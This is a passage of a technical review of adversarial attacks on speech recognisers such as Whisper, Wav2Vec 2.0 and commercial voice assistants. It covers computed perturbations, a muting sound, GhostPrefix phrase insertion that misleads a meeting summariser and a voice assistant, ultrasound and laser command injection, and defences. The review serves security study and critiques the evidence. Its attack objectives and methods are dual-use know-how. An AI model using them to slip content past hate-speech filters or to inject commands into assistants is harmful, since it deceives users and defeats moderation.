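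maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ below a fixed limit

They set the limit by SNR and compared the results with those for ordinary white noise. They also attacked a model from SpeechBrain, an open-source project, which had learned from audiobooks alone. These are the word error rates on 75 audiobook clips:

| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Computed, 40 dB | Computed, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
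| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

A computed sound with one ten-thousandth of the speech's energy degraded Whisper large about as much as white noise with the same energy as the speech. This 40 dB difference is close to the 42 dB in the linear example, but that is partly coincidence, because Whisper is not linear and the clips are usually longer than a second.

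The comparison between SpeechBrain's model and Whisper small is the most informative, because the two models are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise, but the two had almost the same error rate under attack. Whisper's varied training data helped with noise but gave it no visible advantage against a computed perturbation.

Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The usual targeted method had trouble because the first piece of text was unusually hard to change. After they gave that piece more weight in the loss, the attack succeeded on 9 to 17 of the 17 test recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. For the large version it succeeded on 14, but the perturbations were louder, with an average SNR of 26.6 dB. They write that they counted only attacks above 30 dB as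 successes, which does not fit this average, so the figure for the large model is doubtful.

Multilingual versions of Whisper have another weakness: they identify the language before they transcribe, and changing that decision is easier than changing a whole sentence. With perturbations at 45 dB, Olivier and Raj made Whisper medium misidentify the language of recordings in seven languages. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, and often to 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For the rare languages, the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the real language and the wrong one. Italian, which is better represented, was affected somewhat less.

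These attacks take minutes of computation for each recording, so they could not keep up with a live speaker. They are a more realistic threat to software that transcribes uploaded files. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that uses Whisper to detect hate speech. Someone could alter a recording of hate speech before uploading it, so that people would still hear it but the filter would receive a harmless or meaningless transcript.

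### Recognisers compared under attack

Speech Robust Bench applies the same untargeted attack to many recognisers. The attack computes a new perturbation for each utterance, at SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. At 10 dB the perturbation would often be easy to hear. Shah and colleagues used software that Olivier and Raj had written, and Raj is an author of both papers, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

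The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the WER, averaged over these strengths. The scores for ordinary damage are averages from the noise, echo and voice tests, and lower scores are better. HuBERT is a model from Meta that resembles Wav2Vec 2.0.

| Model | Decoder | Ordinary damage | Attack: average | Attack: audiobooks | Attack: TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | CTC | 42.4 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 17.9 |
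| HuBERT XL | CTC | 33.5 | 36.8 | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| Whisper large | attention | 13.0 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Whisper medium | attention | 15.4 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Canary | attention | 17.5 | 61.7 | 61.7 | not reported |
| Parakeet | transducer | 15.0 | 69.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Parakeet | CTC | 15.9 | 71.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Whisper base | attention | 33.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 80.3 |

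Across the nine English models in the main results, the correlation between a model's rank in the ordinary tests and its rank under attack is only about −0.3. Wav2Vec 2.0 large did worst in the ordinary tests and best under attack, but Whisper large beat Canary in both, and Whisper base did badly in both.

Even this weak pattern depends on the TED talks. On audiobooks, Whisper large and Wav2Vec 2.0 large were nearly equal, at 43.6 and 44.3 points. Canary's figure comes from audiobooks alone, so comparing it with the other models' averages is misleading. In Spanish, the attack raised WER by 65.0 points for Whisper large and 71.0 for the large Wav2Vec model, but by only 33.8 for a smaller Wav2Vec model.

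Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC models resist attacks better than attention models. A plausible reason is that one early error can cause many more in an attention decoder, but not in a CTC decoder, which chooses each symbol separately. Attention decoders can also add long stretches of text that nobody spoke. In Spanish, the attack raised the WER of Whisper base by 159.5 points, which requires many inserted words.

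The two Parakeet models are a better test of this idea, because they come from the same family and are the same size. The CTC version did slightly worse than the transducer, and worse than Canary and Whisper large, which have attention decoders. DeepSpeech and MMS, a multilingual recogniser from Meta, are also CTC models, and on the TED talks the attack raised their error rates by 51.5 and 53.1 points. A CTC decoder alone therefore cannot explain why Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT did so well on these talks.

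### Whether one attack can compare models fairly

The good results on the TED talks may also mean that the attack worked badly on those models. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because the search may have missed it. The measured error rate is therefore a minimum for what a skilled attacker could achieve, and the true worst case may be much higher for some models than for others.

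Changes to the attack method can make the same recogniser look much weaker. Carlini and Wagner reduced the average perturbation for DeepSpeech from −31 to −38 dB by improving the loss function, though these quieter attacks were only sure to work with the simplest way of choosing letters from the network's output. When Schönherr and colleagues spread the target phrase evenly over the recording, Kaldi's output differed from the target by 64% of the words. Matching the phrase to the most suitable moments in the recording reduced the difference to 36% and also made the perturbation quieter. Whisper looked fairly resistant to the usual targeted attack until Olivier and Raj changed the weight given to the first piece of text.

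Their results also suggest that the attack in Speech Robust Bench was not as strong as it could have been. At 35 dB, Olivier and Raj raised the WER of Whisper large by 43.7 points on audiobooks. Shah and colleagues raised it by an average of 43.6 points across four attack strengths on the same collection, although three of the four allowed a louder perturbation. Louder perturbations should do considerably more damage, since going from 40 to 35 dB added 11 points in the earlier experiment. The two teams used different versions of Whisper large and different samples of clips, which may partly explain why the average was not higher.

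A fairer comparison would use several attacks on each model, adapt them to its decoder, and keep the worst result for each recording. It would also check whether a longer search still raises the error rate, since a search that is still improving has not found the model's limit. But the result would then depend on how much effort the researchers put into attacking each model, while a fixed attack is easy to repeat.

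Comparing models with one fixed attack is more trustworthy when they differ mainly in size. On audiobooks, the attack raised the WER of Whisper's base, small, medium and large versions by 96.7, 71.1, 51.9 and 43.6 points, and Olivier and Raj found the same order. Larger versions of Whisper seem harder to attack, though the large one still gets about a third of the words wrong at 40 dB.

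## Attacks on unknown speech and unknown recognisers

The attacks on single recordings needed a finished recording, the recogniser's internal numbers and time to compute. Someone who wants to falsify the notes of a live meeting doesn't know what people will say next, and the transcription service may run a model that only its owner can inspect. Most published attacks get around one of these obstacles but not both.

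### One sound for many sentences

The simple linear recogniser with 16,000 weights shows how one added sound can spoil many recordings. The attacker chose every change from the weights alone, so the same added sound raises the score of any recording by 0.16. In a real network, the best changes depend on the recording, but if they are similar enough across many recordings, a single added sound can still work on most of them.

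Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, found a single sound that spoils DeepSpeech's transcripts of most recordings it is added to. Their program went through 5,000 recordings in turn. Whenever the sound it had built so far failed to spoil a transcript, the program computed a small addition that would, added it, and cut off anything above a fixed loudness limit. The finished sound lasted about nine seconds and worked on 89% of new recordings. A transcript counted as spoiled if the number of changed characters exceeded half the length of the original transcript.

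The universal sound peaked about 32 dB below the peak of the speech. Carlini and Wagner needed almost the same level for perturbations they computed separately for each recording, though theirs also had to produce a chosen sentence. At −42 dB, the universal sound still worked 56% of the time.

An attacker with such a sound no longer needs to know the speaker's words, but must play the sound under the whole utterance. Liu and colleagues describe an intermediate step, AdvPulse (2020), which uses a sound of less than a second that can start at any moment. Its developers showed that it worked on systems that identify speakers or choose between ten commands. Controlling the output of these systems is much easier than controlling an unrestricted transcript.

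### Silencing Whisper before anyone speaks

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, put the attack sound before the speech instead of on top of it. Their attack exploits the end-of-text symbol, which makes Whisper's decoder stop. The decoder can output this symbol at any step, and if it does so at the first, the transcript is empty. The attacker therefore has to force only one symbol, which is the same whatever the person goes on to say, whereas a sentence-length targeted attack has to get every piece of text right.

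The search therefore looks for a sound a that makes the end symbol as likely as possible as the first piece of text y₁, across many recordings xⱼ:

maximise Σ log P(y₁ = end | a followed by xⱼ)

An attention decoder is vulnerable to this attack because it can stop before going through the rest of the audio. A CTC model has no end symbol, so a sound at the start cannot cut off everything after it in the same way.

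Raina and colleagues computed a separate 0.64-second sound for each of eight versions of Whisper, from tiny to medium. These sounds caused Whisper to produce an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of new audiobook clips, depending on the version. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The few clips that still produced text were mostly long. For one medium version, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the other clips, and the attack shortened their average transcript to 25 words. The sounds often also worked on other collections of speech and when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing.

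A listener would probably hear such a sound as a short burst of static. Like the perturbations of Olivier and Raj, it could get hate speech past an automatic filter. Someone could also put it before a private conversation to stop others from transcribing the conversation automatically.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried a looser goal, partial suppression, in which the end symbol may come anywhere among the first few pieces of text. They hoped this would make the attack more robust and harder to notice. The share of empty transcripts rose from 80% to 98% with Whisper tiny but fell from 95% to 23% with Whisper small, where the researchers say the search had not converged. In another set of results, they report 99.5% empty transcripts and an average transcript length of over 120 for the same attack on Whisper small, which cannot both be right. The evidence for partial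 suppression therefore comes from one very small model. They also found that, on these two models, sounds quieter and shorter than those of Raina and colleagues kept most of their effect.

### GhostPrefix

A silenced recogniser is a nuisance, but a false transcript can do more harm. GhostPrefix, the attack by Liu and colleagues, puts a sound lasting between half a second and three seconds in front of the speech to achieve one of three goals. They tested it on 13 open models: three versions of Wav2Vec 2.0, six of Whisper and four of Omnilingual ASR. These are the average results when they fed in the sound as part of a file:

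| Goal | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a phrase before the real words | 13 | transcript begins with the phrase | 97.6% |
| Replace the whole transcript | 8 | transcript matches the chosen sentence exactly | 93.4% |
| Spoil the transcript | 8 | WER | 118% |

(The individual rates for replacement average 94.4%, slightly more than the figure Liu and colleagues give.)

With the first goal, someone says "do not delete the file" and the transcript reads "give me a wrong answer do not delete the file". The search rewards both the inserted phrase and a correct transcript of everything after it, since garbled text would make a reader suspicious. Keeping the rest correct worked less well on Whisper, whose versions changed about 15% of the remaining words on average, compared with under 3% for the other models.

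In Liu and colleagues' tests of inserted phrases, the five CTC models wrote the phrase in 98% of cases on average, slightly more often than Whisper, and made fewer errors afterwards. These results don't support the paper's argument that attention decoders are especially vulnerable to a sound at the start, because each new word depends on the earlier ones. A plausible explanation for the results is that a CTC model only has to mistake the opening sound for the phrase, and its output there doesn't directly affect its later output.

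Replacing the transcript does depend on the type of decoder. The attack sound makes the decoder write the attacker's sentence and then the end symbol, so it stops before transcribing the real speech. The attack that silenced Whisper used the same method without the sentence. The researchers tested replacement only on the eight models whose decoders write text piece by piece. Its lowest success rate was 83.9%, on Whisper Large v3.

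For the third goal, the researchers first tried to make the correct words unlikely. This barely affected the largest models, with a WER of 16% for Large v3 and 8% for its Turbo version. They then looked for a sound that pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from those for clean speech, which raised the WERs to 103% and 101%. An empty transcript also has a WER of 100%, so this attack may partly be another way of silencing Whisper.

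For the over-the-air tests, the researchers made the sounds resemble a phone notification or a car horn and allowed for distortion from rooms and equipment when computing them. A portable loudspeaker played the sound while a phone or the car's speakers played the victim's speech. The attack inserted phrases in 91.5% of recordings and replaced the transcript in 89.5%. These are averages across an office, a studio flat and a car. In the car, success was lowest at 40 to 50 miles per hour, between 73% and 83%. They report that the attack also remained effective when five people spoke freely to a laptop running Whisper base.

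But the conditions favoured the attacker. The indoor loudspeaker stood only 10 or 20 cm from the laptop, and the tests covered just three models. Apart from the live conversations, they used only two speech samples indoors and one in the car. Twenty listeners also rated the attack sounds less natural than real environmental sounds, at between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 compared with 4.1. Since a notification lasts a second and few people listen to it closely, a victim might still ignore it, but the experiment did not test this.

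In two demonstrations, the false text affected other software that used the transcript. Meetily, an open-source note-taking tool, transcribes meetings with Whisper and has a language model summarise them. Shortly before the end of a recorded meeting, the loudspeaker played a sound that inserted "Next week's meeting is cancelled" into the transcript, and the cancellation appeared in the summary. In the other demonstration, someone asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The false text "Give me a wrong answer" appeared at the start of the transcript, and the assistant replied "Albuquerque, New Mexico".

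In both cases the later software worked as intended on a false transcript, and someone who reads only the summary cannot spot the mistake. These are single examples, so they cannot show how often an inserted sentence would end up in a summary. All the speech was in English, and Liu and colleagues had full access to every model they attacked.

### Guessing the next words

A universal sound has to work on every possible sentence, which limits how well it can work on any one of them. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to give the attacker more information. Their program transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech and uses a language model to predict the likely continuation. A second network then uses this audio and the text to generate a three-second perturbation for the speech that comes next.

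The victim was a large Wav2Vec 2.0 model with a WER of about 2% on clean audiobooks. With perturbations at 20 dB, the highest WER was 35.6%, about three times what an earlier attack for live speech achieved. These are the averages over the four listening times, for different delays between listening and playing the perturbation:

| Delay | Universal sound | Sound heard so far | Sound and predicted text |
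|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 seconds | 13.9% | 17.1% | 19.2% |
| 1 second | 12.2% | 14.2% | 17.0% |

The 35.6% figure applies only if the program produces perturbations instantly, but it needs 0.6 seconds on average. Any delay removes most of the advantage, so a real attacker's gain over a program without the predicted text would be closer to two or three percentage points.

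It is also unclear why the text helps. When the researchers replaced the predicted text with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words, the average WER without delay was 17.9%, ten points lower than with the predictions. If the text helped by showing what comes next, accurate text should have helped more. Xie and colleagues conclude only that a text channel helps and that the prediction does not need to be right.

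### The dispute over transfer

An attacker who cannot inspect a recogniser may design a sound to fool another model and rely on it transferring to the target. Liu and colleagues did not study transfer, but their voice assistant demonstration includes a small test of it. Zoom transcribed the same conversation at the same time, and its transcript contained the question without the inserted phrase. The researchers take this as a sign that a human listener would not hear the phrase either. It is better evidence that a sound computed for Whisper had no visible effect on Zoom's recogniser, at least on this occasion.

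Wong and Shen found no transfer even within the Whisper family. The sound they made for Whisper small silenced that model in 95% of cases but never silenced Whisper tiny, and the sound they made for tiny never silenced small.

The doubts about transfer go back to work by Hadi Abdullah and colleagues. Their overview of attacks, *SoK* (2020), describes a test that made the attacker's task as easy as possible. The researchers chose as targets the transcripts that the first recogniser had ranked second and third most likely, rather than malicious commands. For instance, "Mary had a little lamb" only had to become "Mary belittled a lamb". An attack succeeded if another recogniser produced the same wrong transcript. In later work, which Xie and colleagues cite, Abdullah and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real recognisers. *Recent improvements of ASR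 models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2 failed to transfer even between two copies trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that perturbations fail to transfer because they fit one model too closely, rather than because the models are too different, which is the usual explanation, and that more robust perturbations can transfer. In its experiments, five out of ten commands worked on other recognisers at a moderate SNR. This shows that targeted transfer is possible, though ten commands are too few to give a reliable success rate.

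Making a second recogniser output a chosen sentence is so hard partly because there are so many possible transcripts. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) points out that image attacks often have only ten labels to choose from. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, there are about 10²⁶ sequences of five words. A perturbation can easily make a second recogniser get the sentence wrong, but it is very unlikely to produce the particular wrong sentence the attacker chose.

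That paper nevertheless presents targeted attacks that transfer between models with self-supervised pretraining. In this kind of training, a network first learns from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for instance by predicting parts that the developers have hidden. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller transcribed collection. Many recognisers start from the same few pretrained networks, so a sound that disturbs one may disturb others that inherited the same weaknesses. (*TransferBreaker* (2026) is one attempt to protect fine-tuned models from this.)

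This makes Abdullah and colleagues' result less reassuring but doesn't refute it, because they mainly tested recognisers that were trained separately. If a company fine-tunes a public model, its private recogniser may still resemble one the attacker can download.

Untargeted attacks transfer more easily. Neekhara and colleagues tried their DeepSpeech sound on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different kind of network. At −30 dB it worked on 63% of recordings, compared with 88% on DeepSpeech. At −38 dB the gap was wider, at 27% against 72%. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) found that attacks transfer better when they are developed on a recogniser that is hard to fool. Audio that defeated Google's model for phone calls worked on every other model at least 42% of the time. *DUAP* (2026) notes that some attackers also compute a sound on several models at once, which makes it less dependent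 on the quirks of any one of them.

However, Xie and colleagues found that their perturbations for Wav2Vec 2.0 did not work equally well on other recognisers. The perturbations raised the WER of HuBERT, which has similar pretraining and also uses CTC, from about 2% to as much as 19%, but the WER of Whisper small stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean value of 4%. The researchers conclude that such perturbations do not transfer from CTC models to attention models.

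### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

A different kind of attack does cross between these types, at least in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that changes to individual samples transfer badly because they depend on fine details of one network. Their attack changes a description of the speech instead. A pretrained network, the encoder E, turns the recording x into vectors that represent its speech sounds. The program adds a small change δ to these vectors, and a vocoder V, a network that produces audio from such vectors, turns the result back into a recording:

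x′ = V(E(x) + δ)

The search adjusts δ until Whisper small no longer recognises the correct words, while penalising unsteady or shrill results. The output is slightly altered speech, with no separate layer of noise. The vocoder alone does little damage. When the researchers left out the part of the search that attacks the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings.

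On Whisper small itself, the attack raised the WER to 75.4%, compared with 99.5% for the muting sound of Raina and colleagues. The new attack did better than the muting sound on models that the search had never used, raising the WER to 53.0% for Whisper large, 42.1% for a Wav2Vec 2.0 model and 39.8% for HuBERT. Averaged over the transfer tests, which included recognisers with defences, its WER was 26.6 points higher than that of the strongest earlier method.

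Liao and colleagues also attacked versions of Whisper small with defences against such attacks. Some had been trained on attacked recordings, and others filtered or cleaned the audio first. The new attack still produced a WER between 57% and 79%, while most earlier attacks lost much of their effect. In a first test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings played the same way.

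Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a WER of only 5.47%. They heard no difference between the original and the altered version in 86% of pairs, and noticed no distortion in 92% of the altered clips played without the original.

The size of the attack's lead over earlier methods is less certain than the finding that it transfers to other models. Decibel limits make little sense for an attack that rebuilds the whole recording, so the researchers set a minimum for estimated sound quality instead. For each method, they then picked the version that did the most damage to Whisper small. As the muting sound shows, the best attack on one model can be among the worst on others, so some earlier methods might have transferred better if the researchers had picked different versions.

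The results weaken the idea of a fixed barrier between CTC and attention models. Xie and colleagues failed to transfer an attack from CTC models to Whisper using short bursts of added noise, while Liao and colleagues succeeded in the opposite direction using rebuilt speech. Either the direction or the kind of change could explain the difference. The second attack needs the complete recording and about ten seconds of computation for each utterance, so it cannot be used while someone is still speaking. It also cannot make a recogniser output a chosen sentence, and the researchers have not tried it on commercial services.

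### Learning from the transcripts alone

Attackers can also work without a second model by sending the target many slightly different recordings. They compare the transcripts and keep the changes that help. But small changes often don't alter the transcript, so attackers learn nothing from those attempts.

Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, tried to learn more from each attempt by measuring how far the transcript's meaning had moved from the original. They reached a WER of 50% on Whisper, but only with an SNR of 1.5 to 4 dB. At that level the speech has at most two and a half times the energy of the added noise, so anyone would hear the noise. In Olivier and Raj's tests, plain white noise at 0 dB gave Whisper base a WER of 78%, so much of the attack's effect may come from the loudness of the noise rather than from the search.

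## Attacks played to real microphones and devices

Voice assistants on phones and smart speakers usually receive sound only through a microphone, so an attacker cannot give them an audio file directly. Most perturbations stop working once a loudspeaker has played them across a room. Researchers have either computed perturbations that tolerate the resulting distortion or exploited the physics of the microphone instead of attacking the recogniser.

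### What a room does to a perturbation

Loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies, strengthen others and add faint noise. Any part of a perturbation at frequencies the equipment cuts off never reaches the recogniser.

Echo distorts a perturbation in a more complicated way. Suppose the perturbation contains a 1,000 Hz tone, and a wall reflects it to the microphone along a path 17 cm longer than the direct one. The reflection arrives half a cycle late, so its peaks line up with the troughs of the direct sound. If the reflection has 60% of the direct sound's amplitude, the tone drops to 40% of its original amplitude. A 2,000 Hz tone arrives a full cycle late and grows to 160%. Moving the microphone a few centimetres changes which frequencies the echo strengthens or weakens.

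Recognisers can usually still transcribe speech with echo, because they have been trained on many recordings that contain it. A perturbation computed for an audio file depends on thousands of small changes that all push the transcript the same way. Echo mixes each change with delayed copies of the others, so many of them no longer push the transcript that way.

### Averaging over many rooms

The attacker rarely knows the impulse response of the victim's room, but can search for a perturbation that works in many different rooms:

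minimise the average over h and w of L(f(h ∗ (x + δ) + w), t) + α · ‖δ‖

Here h is the impulse response of one room, ∗ adds that room's echo, and w is random noise. As in the attacks on files, the other terms balance a low loss L for the target text t against a weak perturbation, with α as the weight. At each step, the program picks some rooms at random and changes the samples in the direction that helps most on average, so a change that helps in one room but hurts in the others tends to disappear.

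Qin and colleagues simulated rooms, varying the dimensions, the echo and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, instead used 615 impulse responses that other researchers had recorded in real places. Yakura and Sakuma also limited the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces well.

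The researchers attacked DeepSpeech, to which they had full access. They hid each of three phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in two four-second music clips, one by Bach and one by the pop act Owl City. For all six combinations, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase ten times out of ten. This worked both from a loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone and over FM radio.

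The 100% success rate is probably too optimistic. For each combination, the researchers played 500 versions from successive stages of the search, ten times each. They then reported the version with the weakest perturbation among those that succeeded all ten times. A version that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. An attacker would also find it hard to run such a long test in the victim's room.

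The perturbations were fairly strong, with SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB relative to the music. Without the simulated rooms, the attack still worked for "hello world", but the perturbation had to be stronger than the music, at an SNR of about −4 dB. With the rooms, the SNR was 9.3 dB for Bach and 11.8 dB for Owl City, so averaging over rooms cut the perturbation's energy by a factor of 20 to 40. Averaging over rooms was not enough by itself, because the attack failed whenever the researchers left out either the random noise or the frequency limit.

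Yakura and Sakuma played each of the six clips to 25 people. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, often comparing it to a bad phone connection, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Even with a list of eight phrases to choose from, at most 8% picked the right one, which is no better than guessing.

### Songs aimed at commercial assistants

Earlier the same year, *CommanderSong* (2018) attacked Kaldi by hiding commands in songs, again with full access. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports a 100% success rate for these songs when supplied as files. They also worked over the air at up to about 1.5 metres, but their SNR was below 2 dB. In a listening test cited by Yakura and Sakuma, about 65% of people noticed abnormal noise, though only 2.2% realised the words had changed.

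The songs also fooled iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech service used in apps such as WeChat, but not DeepSpeech. *SoK*, the survey by Abdullah and colleagues, suggests that iFLYTEK was probably running a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. If so, this is another private product that inherited the weaknesses of a public model.

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used altered songs to attack products whose internals they could not see: Google Home, Google Assistant, Siri, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. Their method needed about 1,500 requests to the target and 4.6 hours, and it worked at distances from 5 cm to 2 metres. For 98% of the commands they tried, they found at least one song that worked, though not necessarily every time.

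The music was meant to sound normal, but according to the website for *Devil's Whisper*, the commands in it become easier to understand once the listener knows what they are. A fair test therefore needs listeners who, like most victims, don't know about the attack.

### The critique by Abdullah and colleagues

*SoK*, by Abdullah and colleagues, compared 18 attacks on speech and speaker recognisers and concluded that most would not work on real products. Of the 12 attacks meant to sound clean to people, only three had worked over the air: Yakura and Sakuma's attack, CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper.

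The survey's objections concern access, cost and distance. Companies keep the internals of Alexa and Siri secret, so white-box attacks cannot target them directly. Attacks that learn from a service's responses may need hundreds of thousands of requests, and many services charge for each one. Sounds played over the air have a short range, and background noise easily ruins them. The survey gives the average American room as 11 by 16 feet, so a loudspeaker in the opposite corner from the device would be about six metres away, three times the longest range of the three attacks. Only one attack in the survey had worked over a phone line, and it could cause errors in a transcript but not control what the new words were.

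The critique is broadly convincing but contains some errors. Abdullah and colleagues write that clean attacks over the air require white-box access, but their table correctly lists Devil's Whisper as a black-box attack. The table also gives 18 hours as the time needed for Yakura and Sakuma's attack, but that was how long it took to play all the test versions of one combination, not to compute a perturbation.

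The survey is more favourable to attacks that exploit how recognisers measure sound. A spectrogram discards some information about the shape of the wave, so two recordings can sound very different but produce nearly the same spectrogram. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) used this to turn spoken commands into noise that people could not understand. In tests with audio files, the attack succeeded in four out of four cases on Google's and Microsoft's speech services, three out of four on IBM's and two out of four on Wit.ai. The attack needed only a few requests and a few seconds. However, the researchers tested it over the air at only about a foot, and anyone nearby would hear a strange noise.

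Later work answers some of the objections. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* presents NI-Occam, an attack that needs no requests to the target. Played over the air, it had an average success rate of 52% on Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and iFLYTEK. Its SNR averaged 9.65 dB, so the added sound had about a ninth of the energy of the original audio. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites an earlier attack that worked at up to six metres, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone.

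These attacks overcame different obstacles, but overcoming all of them at once is harder. GhostPrefix worked in a moving car in 2026, but its developers had full access to the recogniser. *PhantomSound* (2023) reported that most attacks had not succeeded on commercial devices, and that CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper could not guarantee success when the user interfered. Karla Markert, a researcher at the Fraunhofer institute AISEC in Germany, says attacks need careful preparation and suitable conditions.

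### Commands carried by ultrasound

A hardware attack avoids most of these difficulties because it does not have to fool the recogniser. The microphone delivers a normal spoken command that nobody in the room has heard, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* therefore leaves hardware attacks out of its survey of weaknesses in recognisers. Training a recogniser to resist perturbations would not help against them.

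Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used ultrasound, which is sound above the 20,000 Hz limit of human hearing. If m(t) is the recorded command and f is an ultrasonic frequency, the attacker plays

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

This is a tone too high to hear, whose strength rises and falls with the voice. The output of an ideal microphone would be proportional to s. A real microphone also adds a small squared term:

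output = A · s + B · s²

Since cos²(2πft) equals ½ + ½ · cos(4πft), the squared term becomes

B · s² = B · (½ + m + ½m²) + ultrasound near 2f

The term B · m is the original command at its normal pitch. Devices filter out ultrasound, but only after the microphone, when the audible copy already exists. The term ½m² is distortion. When Zhang and colleagues tested a Nexus 7 tablet with a simple tone, the distortion was stronger than the tone itself at some ultrasonic frequencies. At those frequencies, the tablet also failed to recognise commands.

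The researchers tested 16 device models, including phones, tablets, laptops, a smartwatch, an Amazon Echo and an Audi, with seven speech recognition systems. Every model except the iPhone 6 Plus accepted commands, and even that phone responded to the wake word "Hey Siri" from 2 cm.

The microphones faced a powerful laboratory transmitter in a quiet room, which favoured the attack. With a smartphone as the transmitter, the attack worked on an Apple Watch from at most 2 cm away, or 27 cm with an amplifier and a separate ultrasonic speaker. Noise reduced the success rate even with the laboratory transmitter. The Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with simulated office noise, but 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. The shorter "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time with street noise.

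*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a parallel study, reports success rates of 100% on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Echo at two metres. Turning up the power does not extend the range much further, because loudspeakers also have a squared term, which at high power produces an audible version of the command and reveals the attack. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), an array of speakers reached 7.6 metres by dividing the signal among them.

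### Commands carried by light

Microphones also respond to light. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, pointed a laser at a device's microphone opening and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command. The device treated the changes as sound.

The small microphones in phones and smart speakers contain a thin membrane that moves with air pressure and a chip that turns this movement into a voltage. To find out which part reacts to light, the researchers opened one microphone and aimed a narrow beam at each part. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip, where light can produce an electric current directly. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped the signal from the chip, but light on the membrane still produced one. They suspect that the light makes the membrane vibrate, but they did not measure any movement.

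In tests on 17 devices, an attack counted as successful only if the device recognised every command three times in a row. The table compares the greatest distances at which attacks succeeded with those Zhang and colleagues reported for ultrasound. The two experiments used different models.

| Device type | Ultrasound | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speakers | 1.65 m (one model) | 20 m to at least 110 m |
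| Phones | 4 cm to 1.75 m; one model resisted | 5 to 10 m |
| Tablets | about 90 cm | 20 m |
| Laptops | 31 to 58 cm | not tested |
| Smartwatch | 1.11 m | not tested |
| Car | 10 cm | not tested |

The 110-metre range was the full length of the corridor, so the real limit may be higher. A Google Home Mini, which had a shorter range, accepted 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. In a more realistic test, Sugawara and colleagues controlled a Google Home on a windowsill from a tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

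Attacks using light need a clear line of sight and careful aim, so they are much easier against a smart speaker near a window than a phone in someone's hand. The owner may also notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lights or its spoken reply. Ultrasound attacks need less precise aim but have a much shorter range.

The possible harm depends on what the device controls and whose voice it accepts. The smart speakers accepted commands to unlock doors from any voice, which also helps explain why a television can trigger them by accident. The phones and tablets checked for the owner's voice, but only in the wake word. The researchers could therefore combine a synthetic wake word that resembled the owner's voice with a command in a completely different voice.

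### Protecting the microphone

The most direct protection against ultrasound is a microphone that does not pick it up. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted most of these commands without special software, although Zhang and colleagues did not isolate which part of its hardware was responsible. For existing microphones, they propose a circuit that detects a voice command carried by ultrasound before the filter removes the ultrasound. The circuit then reconstructs the command and subtracts it from the recording.

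They also trained a classifier to detect the attack in a recording, because the recovered command differs from normal speech between 500 and 1,000 Hz. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but every recording contained the same words, "Hey Siri", in synthetic voices. This is too little evidence to predict how well the classifier would work in a noisy home or against an attacker who adjusts the signal to hide the difference.

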